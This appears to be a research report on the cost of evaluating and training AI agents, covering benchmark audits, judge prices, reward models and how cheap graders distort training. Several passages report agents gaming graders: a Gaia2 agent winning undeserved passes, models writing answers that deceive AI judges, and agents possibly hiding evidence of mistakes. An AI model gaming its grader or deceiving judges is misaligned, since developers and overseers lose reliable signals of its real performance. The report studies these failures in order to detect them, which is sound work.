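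A review of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench shows both the work involved in checking a benchmark and the value of doing it. The researchers used AI judges to look for failed runs where the task rather than the agent was at fault, then checked every task by hand. They found 25 tasks with contradictory rules, ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or grading. Removing those tasks raised the share of tasks that an average agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

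Agents had solved only about 1.6% of the excluded tasks in every run. Some of these tasks may have been hard rather than faulty, because the search for faults started with tasks that agents rarely solved. But if an answer key is wrong, more runs make the score look more precise without correcting it.

The AI judges could not have identified the faulty tasks alone. According to the manual check, 12 of the 35 tasks flagged by GPT-5 were sound, as were nine of the 33 flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the manual check took half an hour per task, it would have cost $2,500 at $100 an hour. In Ndzomga's HAL data, a typical pass through the airline tasks cost $22, so five passes by each of the 13 agents would cost about $1,400. Reading the logs could therefore have cost more than repeating the whole experiment, but repeating it would not have exposed the faulty tasks.

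*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends defining the purpose of the analysis first, which can save evaluators from reading more than their question requires.

### Who can afford an independent evaluation?

Academic groups, government institutes and journalists often cannot afford to evaluate the strongest agents properly. The EvalEval accounting estimates that comparing six models on PaperBench, with three passes each, would cost more than $150,000. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected running it to cost about $20,000.

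Besides the cost itself, evaluators face spending limits set by AI companies. Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even at its highest tier, so larger evaluations needed special approval. OpenAI gave the HAL team free credits to test its models. Such credits make more evaluations possible, but they don't cover human reviewers, and they make evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate.

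Falling token prices help only partly. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, and small models have become very cheap, but prices at the top of the market have fallen more slowly. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens in September 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 in December 2026. That nearly halves the price of a run of the same length, but running every task eight times would still cost more than four times as much as one run did before. Expert wages don't fall with token prices, so human review will probably take up a growing share of evaluation budgets.

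Sharing logs lets several groups use an evaluation that one of them has paid for. HAL publishes all its logs, which let Ndzomga study the results of 242 benchmark evaluations that cost about $46,000. The EvalEval Coalition offers a common format for such data. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* predicts that using each expensive evaluation twice would save more than all methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. That seems too optimistic, because using an evaluation twice at best halves the cost per use, and Ndzomga's filter already saves about that much or more.

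Sharing the results of human checks may be more valuable. Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that researchers at Amazon had already found 20 of the 25 faults they identified in the same airline tasks. The public list of known faults they propose could have saved them much of this work.

Old logs are little help in evaluating a new model, because at first only the model's developer has logs of its runs. Kirgis and colleagues therefore want developers to release the logs of their own evaluations, with sensitive material removed, or at least give independent evaluators controlled access to them.

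## How does the cost of grading limit training?

An evaluator can grade a sample of runs and estimate the rest, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each run it trains on, because the agent learns from the scores. The agent attempts each practice task several times, a grader gives each attempt a score (the reward), and the training software updates the model to make the actions in the better attempts more likely. Each update changes how the agent behaves, so the next one needs new runs and new scores.

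### How many verdicts training needs

*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes a small agent trained on eight GPUs with 300 updates. Each update used eight attempts at each of 64 tasks, or 512 runs, so training needed 153,600 verdicts, one for each run. That is about seven times the number of runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

Suppose a larger session makes 1,000 updates of the same size, and its runs are as long as those in OSWorld-Pro. It would then need 512,000 verdicts.

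| Grader | Price per run | 512,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 3.1 cents | $16,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 82 cents | $419,000 |
| People at $20 an hour, 30 minutes per run | $10 | $5.1 million |

Human reviewers would need 256,000 hours, or about 128 years of full-time work for one person. Developers also usually train more than once, and each attempt with different settings needs its own verdicts.

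Some training methods need a score for every action, because a single verdict per run gives useful and useless actions the same credit. *PAIR* (2026) estimates that a typical setup needs about 1,500 scores per update, or 770,000 over 500 updates. This is affordable if the judge labels all the steps of a run in one reading. Using a separate, uncached call for every step would cost $8.3 million for the 512,000 runs in the example, at the $16 per run calculated earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol.

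### Waiting for the judge

Grading also takes up training hardware. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), an AI judge assessed every round of searching by an agent in training. Training with the judge took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs for standard training without it. The paper reports a 33% increase in time, but counting the extra GPU, the increase was 66%, from 35 to 58.5 GPU-hours.

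A GPU reserved for an AI judge can also sit idle for most of the training session, because the judge usually can't start grading until a run ends. *RollArt* (2025) reports that training systems used as little as 7.4% of the capacity of GPUs set aside for grading. *RollPacker* (2025) runs the judge on the same GPUs as the model being trained and grades runs while others are still in progress. Grading in parallel made training 1.18 to 1.48 times as fast, depending on the model.

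*SeekJudge* (2026) found that most of the overhead in training computer-use agents was time spent waiting for verdicts. It also found that an agentic judge cost about a hundred times as much as the paper's own judge. An agentic judge that is good value for an evaluation of a few hundred runs can therefore be far too expensive for training.

### Choosing runs for an agent to imitate

Training by imitation needs less grading. The developer collects runs by a strong agent, grades each run once, and trains a smaller model to reproduce the best ones. Grading can still be expensive because the collections are large.

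In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 258,134 coding runs by a large open model. Of these, 155,144 had passed the tests, and 38,382 remained after the team removed duplicates and runs too long for its training setup. The team then had to choose the best 1,024. One method had GPT-4o rate each run's planning, use of evidence, response to failures and efficiency from 1 to 5. At about 28,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens per run, this would cost an estimated $2,750 for the 38,382 runs and $18,600 for all 258,134.

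The other method was a structural score that a program calculates from the log without a language model. A run scores well if, for example:

- the agent works on fewer and fewer files as it closes in on the fault;
- its stated intention matches its next action;
- it makes its first successful edit between 20% and 50% of the way through;
- it tries something different after an error.

The program lowers a run's score when the agent repeats commands or makes no real edit. It takes 43 milliseconds per run, and scoring the whole collection costs 10 to 20 cents in computing time.

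Li and colleagues trained the same 30-billion-parameter model on each selection and tested it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| How the training runs were chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.4% |
| At random | 24.8% |
| Shortest runs | 24.2% |
| Lowest structural score | 21.8% |
| Highest structural score | 27.6% |
| Highest GPT-4o rating | 28.4% |

GPT-4o chose slightly better training data than the program did, but the difference was only four tasks out of 500. Li and colleagues trained each version once, so chance could easily explain the difference. The structural score beat random selection by 14 tasks, which is more convincing but still not certain.

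The program can't assess whether a fix makes sense. In one case, it ranked a run in which the agent duplicated some code without solving a timing problem above one in which the agent traced the crash to a missing flag and fixed it in one line. A developer could use the program to pick the 5,000 most promising runs and have GPT-4o read only those, for about $360. Newer models have also made judging cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna could read all 38,382 runs for about $220 if its output were as short as GPT-4o's.

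The structural score would be much riskier as a reward in reinforcement learning, because an agent trained on it could learn to time its first edit and vary its commands without writing better code. The agent that produced the runs in this study had never trained on the score.

### Scoring every action

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether specialised models can make step-level scores affordable. It compared six judges on 462 runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table. Three judges were decision models, which return a choice or a number instead of written text. One of these was JEV, the cheap verdict service compared earlier with GPT-6 Astra. The other three judges used general language models. Each judge saw the whole run and scored how likely each action was to have helped.

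The test uses two kinds of action. A milestone achieves a subgoal, such as heating the mug. A no-op changes nothing and reveals nothing new, such as looking around the same room twice. If a run has four milestones, a perfect judge gives them the four highest scores. If only three of the judge's top four actions are milestones, its milestone miss rate is 25%. The no-op miss rate is calculated the same way from the lowest scores.

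| Judge | Milestones missed | No-ops missed | Cost per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 49.6% | 80.8% | Baseline for the next two rows |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of "yes" only | 41.8% | 51.3% | About 15% less |
| Decider v1.2, built on Qwen3.8-27B | 36.5% | 57.1% | About 43% less |
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 54.1% | 78.4% | Baseline for the next row |
| GPT Decisions, built on GPT-6 Luna | 50.2% | 61.1% | About 28% less |

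Both decision models in the table were cheaper and more accurate than the prompted model they came from, but neither was reliable. Even Decider missed more than a third of the milestones.

Liu and colleagues then used JEV to train a small agent. Training took 19,200 runs of up to 30 actions each, and JEV's scores cost $30.07. That is 5.2 cents per 1,000 scores if every run used all 30 actions. Many runs probably ended sooner, which would make the actual price per score somewhat higher.

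When rewarded only for completing the task, the agent succeeded on 72.8% of ALFWorld test tasks. Adding JEV's score for each action raised this to 82.9%, compared with 77.6% for a model almost five times as large trained without JEV. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the small agent's success rate rose from 56.8% to 71.4%. JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a judge doesn't have to be good at a task to help train an agent for it.

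The wording of the question put to JEV mattered as much as the price. When Liu and colleagues asked JEV whether the task would succeed, instead of whether the action had helped, the agent's success rate fell to 69.3%, lower than without JEV. All the actions in a run share the same outcome, so JEV gave them nearly the same score. This weakness had already shown up in tests on the recorded runs, and such tests cost far less than a training session.

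The results without JEV come from an earlier paper, and the repeated tests don't measure how much the results would differ after a second training session. The runs were also short. JEV reads the whole run for every score, so on runs ten times as long, scoring every action would cost about a hundred times as much.

### Cheaper sources of reward

Developers can avoid paying a large AI judge for every verdict in several ways, each of which leaves the agent something to exploit.

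| Source of reward | Fixed cost | Cost per run | What the agent can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | A checker for each task | Computing and waiting time | Anything the checker ignores |
| Trained reward model | Labelled runs and training | Often a fraction of a cent | Errors in the labels, and behaviour that the labelled runs lack |
| AI verdict on the outcome only | Instructions for the judge | One reading | Convincing claims of success |
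| AI scores for selected steps | A way to select the steps | A partial reading | Steps that nobody scores |
| Rubric with an AI judge | Criteria for each task | One or more calls | Vague criteria and a lenient judge |

Grading with a program isn't always faster than grading with an AI judge. *JURY-RL* (2026) checks mathematical answers with Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Early in training, each update took about 300 seconds, 200 of them for checking. With an AI judge, an update took 180 seconds. Grading programs may also become easier to exploit as tasks grow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a finding that the gap between passing the checks and doing the task correctly widened by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size.

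A trained reward model is the cheapest AI judge per verdict. Sun and colleagues calculated the cost of grading a modest training session with 51,200 runs by computer-use agents. Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $4,000, GPT-5.5 $2,300, and their own small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, $68. The Opus figure looks low, since the price they report for their benchmark implies about $5,000.

The $68 excludes the cost of creating the reward model. Its training data came from 321,631 verdicts by other AI judges, which would cost about $14,000 at GPT-5.5's price. The savings over GPT-5.5 would cover the $14,000 after seven sessions, not counting the cost of collecting the runs and training the model. Other developers can avoid these costs because Sun and colleagues released the model. But the model accepted 42% of the failed runs in their hard subset, compared with 30% for Opus, so an agent trained with it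 would learn from more false successes.

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for web agents, trained on 40,000 comparisons between an expert's action and a worse one. Each assessment cost roughly 0.2 cents, compared with 22 cents for GPT-4o. On a small set of WebArena tasks, the larger version of the model picked the expert's action at every step in 85% of runs, compared with 15% for GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues used the model to choose an agent's next action and left reinforcement learning to future work, so these results don't show whether its scores would stay accurate if an agent were trained to maximize them.

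*PAIR* reduces the computing needed for grading even further by calculating scores from the internal activations of a model that is already running. It estimates that 770,000 scores would take two and a half minutes of computing, compared with 107 GPU-hours for an AI judge. The small scoring components need training first, and they may become less accurate if the activations change as the agent learns.

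Reward models can also have recurring costs. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the agent's own runs so that the model keeps up with the agent's new behaviour. The survey also covers ZeroGUI, which has a judge grade each run several times and accepts the run only if every verdict is positive. This reduces false passes but multiplies the number of judge calls. In SmartSnap, the agent collects a few screenshots as evidence, and the judge reads only those. This makes judging cheaper, but an agent might learn to leave out the screenshot that shows its mistake.

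Developers can also train on fewer tasks. In *DecomposeRL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a model to check factual claims, and each question the model asked required several judge calls. To limit the cost, they reduced about 155,000 claims to 5,464 by removing duplicates and claims that were too easy or probably mislabelled. Training on a random selection of the same size gave worse results.

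### Can a cheap judge cost more in the end?

The argument against cheap judges is that training amplifies their errors. In an evaluation, a judge that wrongly passes 5% of failed runs raises the success rate by at most five percentage points. Training with the same judge rewards the agent for those failed runs, so the agent learns to produce more runs like them.

When a judge passes failed runs by mistake, it distorts the rewards most on hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 2% of its runs, and the judge passes all of these and 5% of the failures. About 71% of the rewards then go to failed runs. If the agent succeeded half the time, the share would be about 5%.

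A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), adds to the problem. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

If the judge passes one of eight attempts, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65. If it passes seven of the eight, each gets only 0.38. An undeserved pass on a hard task is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly as one on an easy task. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) makes the same point and adds that training can reinforce a trick only if the agent happens to try it. To predict the damage, a developer has to check both what the judge accepts and what the agent does.

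Good evidence shows that agents exploit weak graders. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to get undeserved passes from an AI judge, and the team stopped this by adding another check. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that undeserved passes generally do more harm than undeserved failures. Consistently rejecting good work tends to slow learning, while passes that the agent can exploit may stop its progress or ruin the model.

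The number of errors a grader makes is a poor predictor of how much they harm training. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used a checker that accepted one wrong answer for each of 64 problems and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The error rate stayed the same, but when problems shared a wrong answer, the model could be rewarded on many of them for learning one habit. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. A cheap judge with scattered errors may therefore be safer than a more accurate one with a single consistent weakness.

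Paying for AI judges that reason more helps only partly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with non-reasoning judges easily learned to exploit them. Models trained with reasoning judges scored well with a stronger reference judge, but did so by writing answers that deceived AI judges, including those used in a popular benchmark. A developer who checked the result only with another AI judge would have thought the training had worked.

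Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for cheap judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained small models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, with rewards from AI judges that applied expert rubrics. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. At those rates, grading a training session with 96,000 answers would cost about $12,800 with Opus or $43 with Gemma. Across the three fields, models trained with Gemma scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge tested, and achieved 95% of the possible improvement.

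Training with some cheap judges made models worse, though. Gemma and another small model, Qwen3 8B, had about the same F1 (0.76) on hard medical questions, so an accuracy test on a fixed set of answers would not have distinguished the two judges. But training with Gemma gave one of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than before.

Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the training results, and they never trained a model with Opus as the judge. They also didn't test specifically for exploitation, and AI judges graded the final models. The answers had at most 5,000 tokens, so the study is only weak evidence about runs with hundreds of steps, where an agent has more opportunities to hide a failure.

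Whether a cheap judge saves money also depends on the cost of a spoiled training session. In the example with 512,000 runs, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge instead of Sol saves $403,000. If the agent's runs cost 51 cents each, as GPT-5.6 Luna's did on OSWorld-Pro, the developer could repeat the whole session once and still spend less than with Sol as the judge. If they cost $9.56 each, as Sol's did, a session costs $4.9 million, and an additional 8% risk of having to repeat it would cancel out the saving. These prices only roughly approximate the cost of training, and the developer would repeat a session only if someone noticed the problem.

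Noticing a trick that fools the AI judge can be fairly cheap, because training makes a successful trick more common, so a small sample of runs can reveal it. Having Sol regrade a random 1% of the practice runs would cost about $4,200. People should read some runs too, since a trick that fools one AI judge may fool another. Reading 20 random runs after every 100 updates would take them 100 hours in total. If the agent uses a trick in 15% of its runs, each batch of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one example.
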